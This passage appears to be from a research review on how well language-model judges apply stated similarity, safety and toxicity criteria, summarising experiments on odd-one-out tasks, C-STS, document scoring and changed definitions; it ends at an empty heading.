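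Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of defaults, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They gave 77 open models a neutral prompt about 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They used 35,000 choices from each model to build a 30-dimensional map, which they compared with a map based on people's odd-one-out choices. Instruction-tuned models matched people better than models without that training. The number of parameters had little influence once the researchers accounted for other features of the models. Linhardt and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompted answers improved with size, perhaps partly because their models went up to only 9 billion parameters, a range in which some models can barely do the task.

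Instruction tuning also drew objects of the same category closer together on the maps. The training that makes a model more likely to follow a criterion may therefore also strengthen its tendency to compare by category. Nobody has tested this directly, because the study used only a neutral prompt.

### Shape, colour and other features of images

Models can't default to grouping by kind when every object is of the same kind. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o, which accept both images and text, on simple toy shapes. In one task, the model had to pick the odd one out from a set such as three green cubes, a yellow cube and a green cylinder. Picking the cylinder means grouping by shape, and picking the yellow cube means grouping by colour.

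The models generally preferred shape, as people do, but the strength of this preference depended on whether the objects were shown in photographs or described in text. In the odd-one-out task, Gemini favoured shape more strongly with photographs than with descriptions. Claude did the opposite, and GPT-4o seemed to, though its result was less certain. In descriptions, the feature mentioned first had more influence, so a model was less likely to group by shape when given "color red and shape cube" than "shape cube and color red". A preference measured with pictures may therefore not hold for text about the same objects.

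Naming a feature changes how a model represents an image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, showed 36 pictures to Qwen2.5-VL. Each picture had a different combination of six shapes and six colours. They asked about the object's shape or colour, then measured how similar the model's internal representations of the pictures were. If shape organises these representations, two red objects of different shapes should be further apart than a red square and a blue square.

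The model's representations reflected shape more strongly than colour under both questions, although asking about colour reduced the influence of shape and increased that of colour. This resembles a judge that gives more weight to the requested criterion without dropping its default. That comparison is only an inference, because the model was naming features rather than judging similarity. A model can also answer correctly about colour while its representations still mostly reflect shape.

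In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues asked the model about one object's position relative to another and stopped it from updating its representation of the correct object in later layers. This lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, so the changes that a question causes inside the model are part of how it reaches its answer.

How far a prompt can shift a model's preference depends heavily on which cue the prompt names. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built images in which different cues pointed to different objects. In one set, the word for one object lay across a picture of another. In a second, the coarse, blurry pattern came from one picture and the fine detail from another. In a third, each of three pictures supplied one colour channel. The models chose the best of 16 labels for each image,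 first with a neutral prompt and then with a prompt that named the cue to use. The table shows how often they chose the object that each cue supported, excluding answers that matched no cue.

| Cue | Gemma 4 12B, neutral | Gemma 4 12B, cue named | Qwen3.5 9B, neutral | Qwen3.5 9B, cue named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on the right | 27.8% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| Written word | 6.6% | 98.7% | 12.0% | 98.5% |
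| Picture in the background | 48.1% | 68.1% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Coarse pattern | 44.1% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Blue channel | 13.1% | 17.9% | 20.3% | 29.0% |

The strength of the models' default doesn't explain these differences. Without an instruction, both models relied much more on the pictured object than on the written word, yet an instruction reversed this almost completely. They relied almost equally on foreground and background, but an instruction to use one of them shifted their judgments only partway toward it.

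A better explanation is that some cues barely reach the part of the model that reads the instruction. Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each cue in the information that the model's vision component passes on. Several cues that resisted prompting were hard to detect there. When the researchers trained extra inputs for the vision component, the models followed the requested cue 87% to 99% of the time for foreground, background, coarse pattern and fine detail. Prompting the same models had reached 68% at most.

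Choosing a label is a different task from judging similarity, but the same limit probably applies. A judge can't compare two images by a feature it barely detects, however clearly the prompt names it. Examples again worked less well than an instruction. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B chose the lower of two pictures about 95% of the time, whether the examples favoured the upper or the lower one.

### Image triads with a named aspect

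In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of similarity judgments under stated criteria, using much newer models than the word experiments did. They generated sets of three images, or triads, that differed in several ways at once. In a triad showing a golden retriever, for example, one image might have the odd pose, another the odd lighting and the third the odd background. People and models picked the odd one out for a named aspect. The test set has 2,000 triads and more than 20,000 combinations of triad and aspect, most with about five human votes.

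The score is the probability that a randomly chosen person agrees with the model's pick. Guessing gives 33.3%, and two randomly chosen people agree 67.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.6%. A model can score above the human agreement rate. If four out of five people choose the same image, two random votes match 68% of the time, but a model that picks the majority's choice scores 80%.

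Guessing is too low a baseline for judging whether the models followed the instruction. DreamSim, which measures overall image similarity and can't take the named aspect into account, scored 50.5%. Gemini scored 11.5 percentage points higher than DreamSim, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.1 points higher. Those gains suggest that the aspect influenced the models' choices, but they could also come from better vision. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often a model changed its pick when the aspect changed, which would show whether the aspect had an influence.

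The scores also depended on how the models answered. Those above are for models that saw all three images and picked the odd one out. When the models instead rated each pair from 0 to 10, and the researchers worked out the odd one from the ratings, Gemini fell to 58.4% and GPT-5.4 to 55.5%. A direct choice may work better than a score for a judge that has to apply a named criterion.

Each triad in a second test had a reference image and two options produced by image-processing programs. GPT-5.4 agreed with people 77.9% of the time and DreamSim 72.9%. On images of scenes rendered from a new viewpoint, both scored 96.6%. In those triads, one option was probably closer to the reference in nearly every respect, so few were conflict items. For edited photographs, Wang and colleagues had removed triads where people preferred the same option for every aspect. On the remaining triads, GPT-5.4 scored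 69.4%, DreamSim 63.7% and Gemini 70.6%.

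## Do similarity scores for the same two texts follow a changed definition?

AI judges' scores for pairs of sentences change with the stated criterion, and those scores agree moderately well with people's ratings. For whole documents, the evidence comes from one model. A new definition raised or lowered that model's scores, but there is no sign that it changed which differences counted most.

### One pair of sentences, two correct scores

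The main test for sentences is C-STS (conditional semantic textual similarity), which Deshpande and colleagues built in 2023. Each item names a condition, meaning a similarity criterion. In one pair, the first sentence is about a large green ball bouncing on a street and the second is about buying a small green avocado. The pair should score high for the colour of the object and low for its size.

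The researchers searched two collections of captioned photographs for similar pictures and paired their captions. They dropped pairs that shared too many words or had too little in common. Crowd workers then wrote two conditions for each pair, one that makes the sentences similar and one that makes them different, and other workers rated the similarity under each condition from 1 to 5. The dataset has 18,908 instances, each with two sentences, one condition and one rating. Because the two conditions are meant to produce opposite judgments, almost every pair works as a conflict item.

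Deshpande and colleagues describe an ordinary similarity rating, without a condition, as a weighted average:

sim(s₁, s₂) = Σ wᵢ simᵢ(s₁, s₂), with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here simᵢ is the similarity of the sentences in respect i, and wᵢ is how much that respect counts for the person rating them. Suppose the ball and the avocado rate 5 for colour and 1 for size. Someone who gives the two equal weight will answer 3. Naming colour as the criterion should raise its weight to 1, which makes the answer 5. A judge that still gives size a weight of 0.2 will answer 4.2, so a score can show slight leakage that might not change a choice between two options.

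The usual measure on C-STS is the Spearman correlation between a model's scores and people's ratings, multiplied by 100. It compares only the order of the scores, so a judge isn't penalised for scoring consistently high or low. People rated each pair high under one condition and low under the other. A judge that ignores the condition will give the pair the same score both times, so its correlation should be close to zero. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) supports this, reporting correlations of −0.4 and 4.4 for two versions of SimCSE, a small text model, trained on the sentences without the conditions.

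A correlation well above zero is therefore good evidence that a judge uses the condition. The evidence is weaker for models trained on C-STS, because they might learn that some conditions, such as the number of people, usually have low ratings.

Early models did poorly on C-STS. The larger SimCSE model had a correlation of 88 with people's ratings of ordinary sentence similarity. On C-STS, its correlation was only 1.9 before training on the task and 47.5 afterwards. GPT-4 reached 43.6 with four worked examples in the prompt, while GPT-3.5 never got above 17. Explaining the task helped GPT-4, but a longer explanation was no better than a short one. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 21.0 with no explanation, 39.3 with a short one and 32.5 with a long one.

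### Errors in the reference ratings

Faulty ratings partly explain these results. Tu and colleagues rated the 2,834 instances in the validation set again and gave 55% of them a different label. Some conditions asked about information that the sentences didn't contain, such as the colour of a cat that only one caption described. Others were too vague, such as "the table", which could refer to the table's type, shape or size.

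The 55% overstates the number of plain mistakes because Tu and colleagues allowed only the ratings 1, 3 and 5 for conditions that are either met or not, and counted every difference, even between a 4 and a 5. For *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala checked 300 of the original ratings by hand and found 23% inaccurate, about a third of them seriously. Still, the errors were common enough to obscure how well models could perform. Tu and colleagues found that most models' correlations were at least 40% higher with the new labels.

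Some of the original ratings suggest that people don't always keep to a stated criterion either. When the condition was gender, a text about a smiling woman and one about a happy-looking man got a similarity score of 4, perhaps because the raters were comparing moods.

In other cases, the raters may have followed the condition and still disagreed. When the condition was the number of people, a pair of sentences with two and three people got a 4, while a pair with one and two people got a 1. Both ratings are reasonable unless raters are told whether close numbers count as similar. Zhang and colleagues prompted their own judges to give a 5 if the numbers matched and a 1 if they didn't. Naming a criterion may therefore not be enough without explaining in the prompt what counts as a match.

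### Answering the condition before comparing

Tu and colleagues also got a weak judge to follow the condition. They turned each condition into a question, such as "What is the number of people?", and had GPT-3.5 answer it in a word or phrase for each sentence. A model then scored how similar the two answers were. GPT-3.5's scores had a correlation of only 9.1 with the new labels when it scored the sentences directly, but 66.1 when it scored the answers. GPT-4's correlation was about 64 with either method.

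GPT-3.5 could evidently find the relevant information and compare it, but not in a single step. Splitting the task helps because the answers leave out most of what the judge should ignore. After training on the answers, the smaller SimCSE model scored 73.9 with the condition in its input and 73.3 without it. Once a model has reduced the sentences to "two" and "three", including the criterion makes little difference. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) describes InBedder, a model that also treats the instruction as a question and generates an answer before it represents the text.

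The method can fail at either step. When asked for the number of plates in a caption about cake on a plate, GPT-3.5 answered "Two small pieces of cake". GPT-4 often declined to answer when a sentence only implied the answer. For the age of a swaddled baby, it answered "Not specified", while GPT-3.5 answered "Infant". The comparison can also go wrong if a program compares the answers by their wording. Such a program rated "No meat" and "Meat included" as similar because they share a word.

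Later judges did about as well as GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues found that, with the condition and five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 62 with the corrected human ratings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had a correlation of 66. Claude's ratings were also fairly stable, with an agreement of 0.865 over five runs on 100 instances, where 1 is perfect. Both models are now old, so current judges may do better.

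A judge can follow every condition and still have a correlation below 100 because it draws the line between a 3 and a 4 differently from the raters, so a correlation of 66 doesn't mean that the judge ignored a third of the conditions. A more direct measure would be the share of pairs that the judge scores higher under the condition meant to make them similar than under the other one.

### Models trained to take the criterion as input

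Another way to control similarity scores is to train a model on texts paired with criteria. Most such models are embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A program then compares two embeddings, usually by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Embedding models don't give verdicts as judges do, so their results are only indirect evidence about judges. But they show how far a criterion can change a score when a model is trained to follow it.

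*CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example with two captions about tennis players, one in an orange dress and one in a grey uniform. The table shows how people rated the pair and how the embedding model NV-Embed-v2 scored it.

| | Colour of the dress | Name of the game |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 5 |
| Cosine before training on C-STS | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Cosine after training on C-STS | 0.25 | 0.97 |

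Changing the condition moved the score in the right direction by only 0.15 before the training and by 0.71 afterwards.

The method embeds the condition, using the sentence as context. The phrase "colour of the dress" gets a slightly different embedding for each caption. Subtracting the embedding of the phrase on its own leaves mostly what the caption adds, which is orange or grey. Without any training on C-STS, NV-Embed-v2 reached a correlation of 37.6 this way, compared with 22.1 when it embedded the sentence and used the condition as context. A small network trained on the ratings raised the correlation to 74.9.

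Retraining a whole model worked better still. The correlation of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 24.6 to 79.9. But the larger SimCSE model, with only 354 million parameters, reached 79.5 when trained on the corrected data, compared with 47.5 when trained on the original data. The quality of the ratings seems to have mattered more than the size of the model.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trained model can learn the raters' habits as well as the conditions. The corrected ratings also aren't purely human, because they are averages of the original ratings and ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

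A model trained to take instructions may still fail when the criterion changes from one pair to the next. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, used triads of customer messages in which one option shares the reference message's emotion and the other shares its intent. Their score works like the sum of two percentages, how often the model picks the emotion match when asked about emotion and how often it picks the intent match when asked about intent. A model that ignores the question therefore gets 100, and one that always follows it gets 200. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which was trained with instructions, scored 190. But on InstructSTSB, where each sentence pair has its own instruction, its correlation was −1.7. Luo and Chatziafratis suspect that training with one instruction per task teaches a model to shift all of a task's embeddings together, rather than to pick out the words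 that matter for the instruction.

A general language model did better on InstructSTSB, although it was much larger. Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Focusing Condition*, used a method from *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025). They prompted Llama 3 8B to express each text in one word in terms of the condition, and used the model's internal state at that point as the embedding. The correlations were 33.9 on InstructSTSB and 36.2 on the original C-STS ratings, compared with 0 and 3.2 when the prompt named no condition.

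Embeddings made with a named condition still contained other information about the text. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, embeddings made with and without the condition had an average cosine similarity of 0.763. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the part present without the condition, the C-STS correlation rose slightly, to 37.9.

Luo and Chatziafratis also made embedding models follow instructions without training them. They gave a chat model a text followed by a question, recorded how much attention it paid to each word just before answering, and used this to change how much each word counted in the embedding. For bge-large, a model that takes no instructions, this raised the triad score from 100 to 158 and the InstructSTSB correlation from 0 to 20. The chat models' attention depended on the question largely because of instruction tuning, and changing the question affected attention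 much less in versions without it.

### Seven judges and one altered sentence

Comparing documents is harder than comparing captions, because the judge has to weigh a change in one sentence against all the sentences that stayed the same. Aksoy and colleagues tested how seven judges do this. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4.

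The researchers took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and altered one sentence in each. They inserted "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name, place or date with another from the same article. Each judge scored the altered passage against the original from 0 to 100. The researchers also varied the position of the altered sentence, and in half the tests they surrounded it with sentences from an unrelated article. They tested each of the 4,200 combinations of judge, alteration, context and position on at least 100 documents.

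All seven judges received the same definition, which based similarity on underlying concepts and ideas rather than wording. The prompt also described four score bands, from 0–25 for documents with significantly different meanings to 76–100 for documents with identical or nearly identical meanings.

Every judge's average scores were lowest after a negation, higher after a changed name and highest after a swapped conjunction. This order is plausible if the scores reflect how much the alteration changes the sentence's claim. But the negation always added the word "not", so the judges may have reacted to the word rather than to its effect on the meaning.

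The judges used the scale very differently. When they compared a single sentence with its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the original context, GPT-4o scored a swapped conjunction 37 points higher than a negation and Gemma 4 scored it 15 points higher, but the GPT-5.6 models scored it only 5 or 6 points higher.

A sentence and its negation share a topic but make opposite claims. The definition doesn't specify how much topic and claim should each count, so 18 and 52 are both defensible scores, and the difference doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol follows the definition less well than GPT-4o. All seven judges also had the same prompt, so their scores can't show how any of them would respond to a different one. If the prompt asked only about topic, the judge that gave 18 and the judge that gave 52 might both give 100, or neither might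 change its score.

Scores also varied with the alteration's position and surrounding text, which aren't part of the definition. An alteration in the first half of a document lowered the score by up to 5.3 points more than one in the second half for GPT-4o, and by up to 6.0 points more for Gemma 4. For the other judges, the difference was no more than about one point with the original context. Surrounding the altered sentence with unrelated text raised the average score in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that this is because an altered sentence can contradict the rest of its own article, but not unrelated sentences.

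All the judges gave longer documents higher scores, which is reasonable because one altered sentence is a smaller part of a longer document. If the score were the percentage of unaltered sentences, a document of k sentences would get 100(k − 1)/k, which is 50 for two sentences and 90 for ten. With the original context, the average scores of GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash were above this value at every length, while GPT-4o's were below it at nearly every length.

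Individual scores were noisy. When a judge scored the same single-sentence pair twice, it gave the same score between 19% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average. A tester therefore can't learn much from a 10-point change on one pair, but can detect a change of that size in an average over many documents.

### Changing the definition for the same documents

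Aksoy and colleagues tested other prompts on only one judge, Gemma 4. One prompt kept the definition of similarity but removed the descriptions of the score bands. Another used a rubric based on equivalence rather than shared topic, adapted from a standard test of sentence similarity. It reserves scores of 84 to 100 for completely equivalent documents and gives 17 to 33 to documents that share only a topic. The table shows the results with the original context.

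| Prompt | Negated sentence | Swapped "and" or "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition with described bands | Mean of 81 | Mean of about 96 |
| Definition without the bands | Mean of 91 | Mean of about 98 |
| Rubric based on equivalence | Mean of 64 | 75% of pairs in the top level |

The equivalence rubric lowered the scores for negated sentences, as it should have. A negation keeps the topic but reverses the claim, so it reduces equivalence more than topical similarity. Nearly half of the negated pairs got exactly 66, the highest score in the level for documents that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, a description that fits these pairs well.

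However, part of the drop may have come from the descriptions of the score bands rather than from a different definition of similarity. Removing those descriptions without changing the definition raised the average score by 10 points. GPT-4o's scores depended on the bands too. With the original prompt, 78% of its scores for negated sentences in their original context were at the edges of the bands, such as 50, 51, 75 and 76.

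Suppose a judge always treats a negated document as almost the same as the source document, with one important difference. In the original prompt, the closest description is "nearly identical", which allows scores from 76 to 100. In the equivalence rubric, the closest description belongs to a level with a maximum score of 66. The score falls even though the judge compares the documents the same way.

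The results for swapped conjunctions are clearer evidence that the rubric only partly controlled the scores. Swapping "and" with "or" usually changes the meaning a little, though it may make no difference in some sentences. The rubric sets scores of 67 to 83 for documents that differ only in unimportant details. Gemma 4 placed 75% of the swapped pairs above that range, in the level for complete equivalence, which Aksoy and colleagues had expected to remain mostly empty.

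Gemma 4 seems to have detected the swaps. When it placed these pairs in the top level, it most often scored them 98, whereas identical documents almost always got 100. It probably took off a couple of points for the difference but didn't apply the requirement that documents in the top level be completely equivalent.

The prompts changed the level of the scores but not the order of the three alterations. Negation still lowered scores the most and swapping a conjunction the least. Both definitions are compatible with that order, so the result isn't necessarily a failure. But it leaves open whether a prompt can change which differences affect the judge's scores most.

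A definition that should change the order of the scores would test whether the judge follows it. If the prompt asked only whether two documents mention the same people, places and dates, changing a name should lower the score and adding "not" should have no effect. If negated documents still scored lowest, the judge would be using a different definition from the one in the prompt.

### Replacing the judge's score with a formula

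The fourth prompt, under which identical documents averaged only 58, defined similarity by a formula. Gemma 4 listed the facts in each document as triples of subject, relation and object, and a program calculated the score:

score = 100 × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two sets of triples. The numerator counts the triples that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts each distinct triple in either set once.

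Small differences in how the triples were worded lowered the scores of identical documents. One example was a sentence about a half-built sloop being christened Stork on a certain date. The subject of the triple containing the date was "the half-built sloop" in one list and "Stork" in the other. The program counted these as different facts, so the sentence scored 33 against itself. Two lists of two triples would produce that score if they had one triple in common, because they would share one of three distinct triples.

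Longer documents give the model more chances to be inconsistent. Identical documents averaged 71 when they had up to three sentences and 53 when they had 14 or more. Altered documents averaged between 47 and 51, depending on the alteration, so the formula scored a negation and a swapped conjunction almost the same.

The method that helped GPT-3.5 on C-STS also separates finding information from comparing it. It probably worked better than the fact prompt because the model only has to give one short answer to a specific question, and close answers count as matches. With the fact prompt, the model has to extract everything in the document, and only exact matches count. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that accepting partial matches, or running the model at temperature zero, could reduce the problem.

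### A criterion that excludes style

A prompt can also tell the judge what to ignore. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) gave judges three teachers' comments on the same student essay. The prompt asked them to pick the comment that differed most in what it told the student to change, and to ignore features such as tone, style and length. Experienced teachers did the same task. Other experts compared comments on mathematics lessons by what the comments concluded about the students' understanding.

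To measure agreement, the researchers used the Hellinger distance, which can be written as

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the judge's answers and the experts' answers that pick comment i. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the judge and the experts never pick the same comment. GPT-4.1 scored 0.374 on the essay comments, against 0.493 for giving each comment an equal chance. On the mathematics comments, it scored 0.541 against 0.650. It matched the experts' majority choice on 71% of the mathematics triads that they found easy and 44% of those that they found hard, where guessing would give 33%. As with images, judges agreed with people better when they picked the odd one out than when they scored each pair.

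The mathematics results may understate the judge's performance. Giving each comment an equal probability produces a distance of exactly √(1 − √(1/3)), or 0.650, when all the expert answers for a triad are the same. Experts are unlikely to have agreed on nearly every triad, so most triads probably had only one expert answer. The judge would then score worse whenever that expert made an unusual choice.

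Nam and colleagues also rewrote two of the mathematics comments in a more formal style without changing their content. The similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while GPT-4.1's rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%. The small changes in the last two are consistent with judges that ignore style, though two comments are a very small sample. These judges might ignore style by default when they compare ideas, rather than because of the instruction. Asking them which comment differs most in tone would show whether they can also judge style when told to.

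## Why would a judge keep to its own definition?

The main proposed explanation is that a model learns a settled concept in training, and a definition in the prompt has to outweigh it. The strongest tests of this idea concern safety and toxicity, so applying their results to similarity means extrapolating from another kind of judgment.

Alloula and colleagues describe the idea in terms of probability. A judge leans towards one verdict on an item before it takes the definition into account. This starting point is its prior, and the definition acts as evidence that can shift it:

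odds after the definition = odds before it × strength of the definition as evidence

Suppose that after training, the odds are 99 to 1 that a judge will call a certain request unsafe, and that the definition it is given favours "safe" by 20 to 1. Combining the two still leaves odds of about 5 to 1 for "unsafe". If the judge had started at even odds, the same definition would have made them 20 to 1 for "safe". These numbers are invented, and a model need not calculate such odds. But the account predicts that a rule will control a judge better when training hasn't already made one answer much more likely.

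An experiment with unfamiliar words fits this prediction. When Alloula and colleagues explained slang and events from after July 2024 in the prompt, the judges' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 0.06. Explaining regional terms, most of which the judges probably already knew, did not consistently help.

### Thirteen judges and five definitions of safety

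The 13 judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 70B and three models fine-tuned to classify content as safe or unsafe. The largest new test set contained 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the new correct verdict whenever they changed the definition.

The base definition covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. A request was unsafe if it dealt with one of these topics at high severity. Neutral information counted as low severity and was therefore safe. The researchers compared this definition with four other conditions:

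- no definition
- a mixed definition, which made all content about self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe
- a stricter definition, which made any mention of the five topics unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm
- an absurd definition, which made only ball sports unsafe

Removing the base definition changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. The judges could evidently do about as well using what they had learned in training. They may still have given different verdicts with and without the definition, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

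Under the mixed and stricter definitions, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts but should have changed over 15%, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Some of the missing changes may have been unnecessary, since a judge that had already mistakenly called a neutral request unsafe would be right under the stricter definition without changing its verdict. But if that were the main reason they changed so few, accuracy would have risen.

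Judges that responded more to the mixed definition also tended to respond more to the stricter one, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. Responsiveness wasn't consistently related to accuracy, so the most accurate judge may not follow a changed definition.

### The same rules without the word "unsafe"

The judges might have failed because they didn't understand the requests or the rules. To check this, Alloula and colleagues gave them the same rules as a sorting task. The judges had to put each request in class 1 or class 2, and the prompt never mentioned safety.

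With the base definition, accuracy was almost the same in both versions. With the changed definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in the sorting version, though still fewer than they should have. A judge that couldn't understand the requests or apply a rule with several parts should have failed in both versions, so those problems can't be the main explanation.

Changing more verdicts did not always produce more correct ones. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

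| Material | Mixed definition, safety task | Mixed definition, sorting task | Stricter definition, safety task | Stricter definition, sorting task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 57.5% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Multilingual requests with replies | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| English requests with new terms | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| English requests with new terms, with replies | 66.8% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 69.4% |

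Sorting raised accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, but in one of the other two it lowered accuracy by 19 points, to the level of guessing. Relabelling the task is therefore a promising but unreliable remedy, and anyone who uses it should check whether the additional changes are correct.

Besides using different labels, the sorting prompt gave more explicit directions than the safety prompt. It spelled out what belonged in each class for every topic and ended with a rule for combining the topics. Some of the gain may have come from these clearer directions rather than from removing the word "unsafe". The equal accuracy under the base definition doesn't rule this out, because under that definition a judge can fill gaps in the rules with what it learned in training.

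### A rule about ball sports

The absurd definition applied the word "unsafe" to ball sports, which no safety training covers. Alloula and colleagues tested it on 240 short exchanges about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects such as black holes. Most judges scored above 95%. They also did well when the definition covered only non-ball sports or all sports. These judges can therefore apply an unusual meaning of "unsafe", at least when the rule is simple and the content has no connection with harm.

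A harder test applied the ball-sports rule to the multilingual requests, many of which were harmful. None of the requests mentioned sport, so the correct verdict was always "safe". Most judges gave that verdict, but the Claude models, the small model Tiny Aya and the safety judge Nemotron were wrong on more than 15% of the requests.

The simplest version of the explanation doesn't fit this result well. If training makes a judge almost certain that a harmful request is unsafe, the judge should have failed to follow a rule about ball sports on these requests. But most judges followed that absurd rule and failed to follow much smaller changes to the ordinary one.

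When a definition is close to the familiar one, the judge may apply the concept it learned in training and overlook the differences. An absurd rule about ball sports is so different that the judge has nothing familiar to substitute for it. That rule was also much simpler than the other definition, so the fact that judges followed it doesn't show that they would follow an unfamiliar definition with as much detail.

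The controls don't show which kind of training is responsible either. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the cause is safety training after the initial training, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without it. They add that specialised safety judges may be deliberately made more resistant to changed instructions. Developers have a reason to want that, because a user could otherwise talk a judge into approving harmful content, but this reason doesn't apply to a new definition of similarity.

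### A model's own concept of toxicity

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tried to measure a model's own concept directly. They tested nine models, all now old, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral. The main material was five datasets of online comments and game chat, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language.

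The researchers asked each model to describe in its own words what content qualifies as, for example, toxic. They then used six embedding models to compare this description with the dataset's definition:

agreement = (1/6) Σ cos(eₖ(model's description), eₖ(dataset's definition))

Here eₖ is the embedding of a text by model k. With a sixth dataset added, there were 54 pairs of model and dataset.

Agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.74 when the prompt contained no definition. Much of this came from differences between datasets, since some were both easier and closer to the models' descriptions. Removing those differences lowered the correlation to 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.62. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no positive correlation after the same adjustment.

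Models whose own concept is closer to a dataset's definition tend to label that dataset better. But this doesn't show that the concept causes the better labels. A more capable model might both write a better description and classify better, and the adjustment for datasets doesn't remove differences between models. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it is about as wide as 54 independent pairs would give, and the pairs come from only nine models.

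### How many errors a better prompt corrects

Casanova and colleagues also retested each model on the items it got wrong when the prompt named the task but gave no definition or examples. The new prompts added definitions, solved examples or examples chosen by an automatic prompt optimiser. The models corrected 34.8% of their errors, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. Larger models weren't consistently easier to correct. For example, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 37.5% of its errors and the 70B version 31.3%.

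Judging by its description in an appendix, this calculation also counts prompts with definitions from other datasets, so it does not measure only how well correct instructions work. Other figures in the study give an estimate for the correct definition alone. Adding it changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the models must have corrected errors on about 6.5% of the items and made new ones on about 4.8%. They had been wrong on 19.7% of the items, so the definition corrected about a third of their errors.

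These figures also show that a definition can change many verdicts while barely changing accuracy. Alloula and colleagues found equal accuracy with and without a definition, but many verdicts could still have changed.

Errors were harder to correct when the model was confident. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its label. The models corrected 51.8% of errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. Repeated correction helped little in a separate test on six of the models, in which the researchers added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, while showing the model its earlier answers. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of errors overall and 8.5% of the confident ones.

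One would expect this if a strong prior outweighs the prompt. However, when an error persists after the model is given a definition, the model may instead have misread the text, or the human label may be wrong. Some items from game chat were single words such as "noob", which nobody could classify reliably without knowing the conversation.

The pattern also appeared in two tasks besides toxicity, detecting irony and telling opinions from facts. Average accuracy on these was 65.1% without a definition, 68.5% with one and 78.8% with a few examples. The examples corrected 45.0% of the initial errors. The definition lowered accuracy for some models.

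### When the definition is the wrong one

Casanova and colleagues then gave the models definitions from other datasets. Some were narrow and required an attack on a group identity, such as race or religion, while others covered almost anything rude or discouraging. The table shows some of the results. A negative bias means the models called too few texts toxic, and a positive bias means they called too many toxic.

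| Definition in the prompt | Labels changed | Bias | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 11.3% | Reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 23.1% | −12.1 points | 88.1% |
| Hate speech in Fox News comments | 17.5% | −7.2 points | 90.6% |
| General toxicity | 9.2% | +8.8 points | 85.0% |
| Toxicity in gaming | 13.3% | +13.1 points | 88.5% |

As the definitions required, the models called more texts toxic when given broad definitions than when given narrow ones. On the Fox News comments, accuracy against the original labels ranged from 61.6% with the gaming definition to 78.4% with the Twitter one.

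The models' stated confidence hardly changed. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure in their results, but offer a more convincing interpretation in their discussion, which is that the models were reporting confidence in the label given the definition in the prompt. Confidence in that sense needn't fall when a judge correctly follows a mistaken instruction. This is still a problem for someone using the judge, because a high confidence score doesn't show that the prompt contains the right definition.

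### Why the two studies seem to disagree

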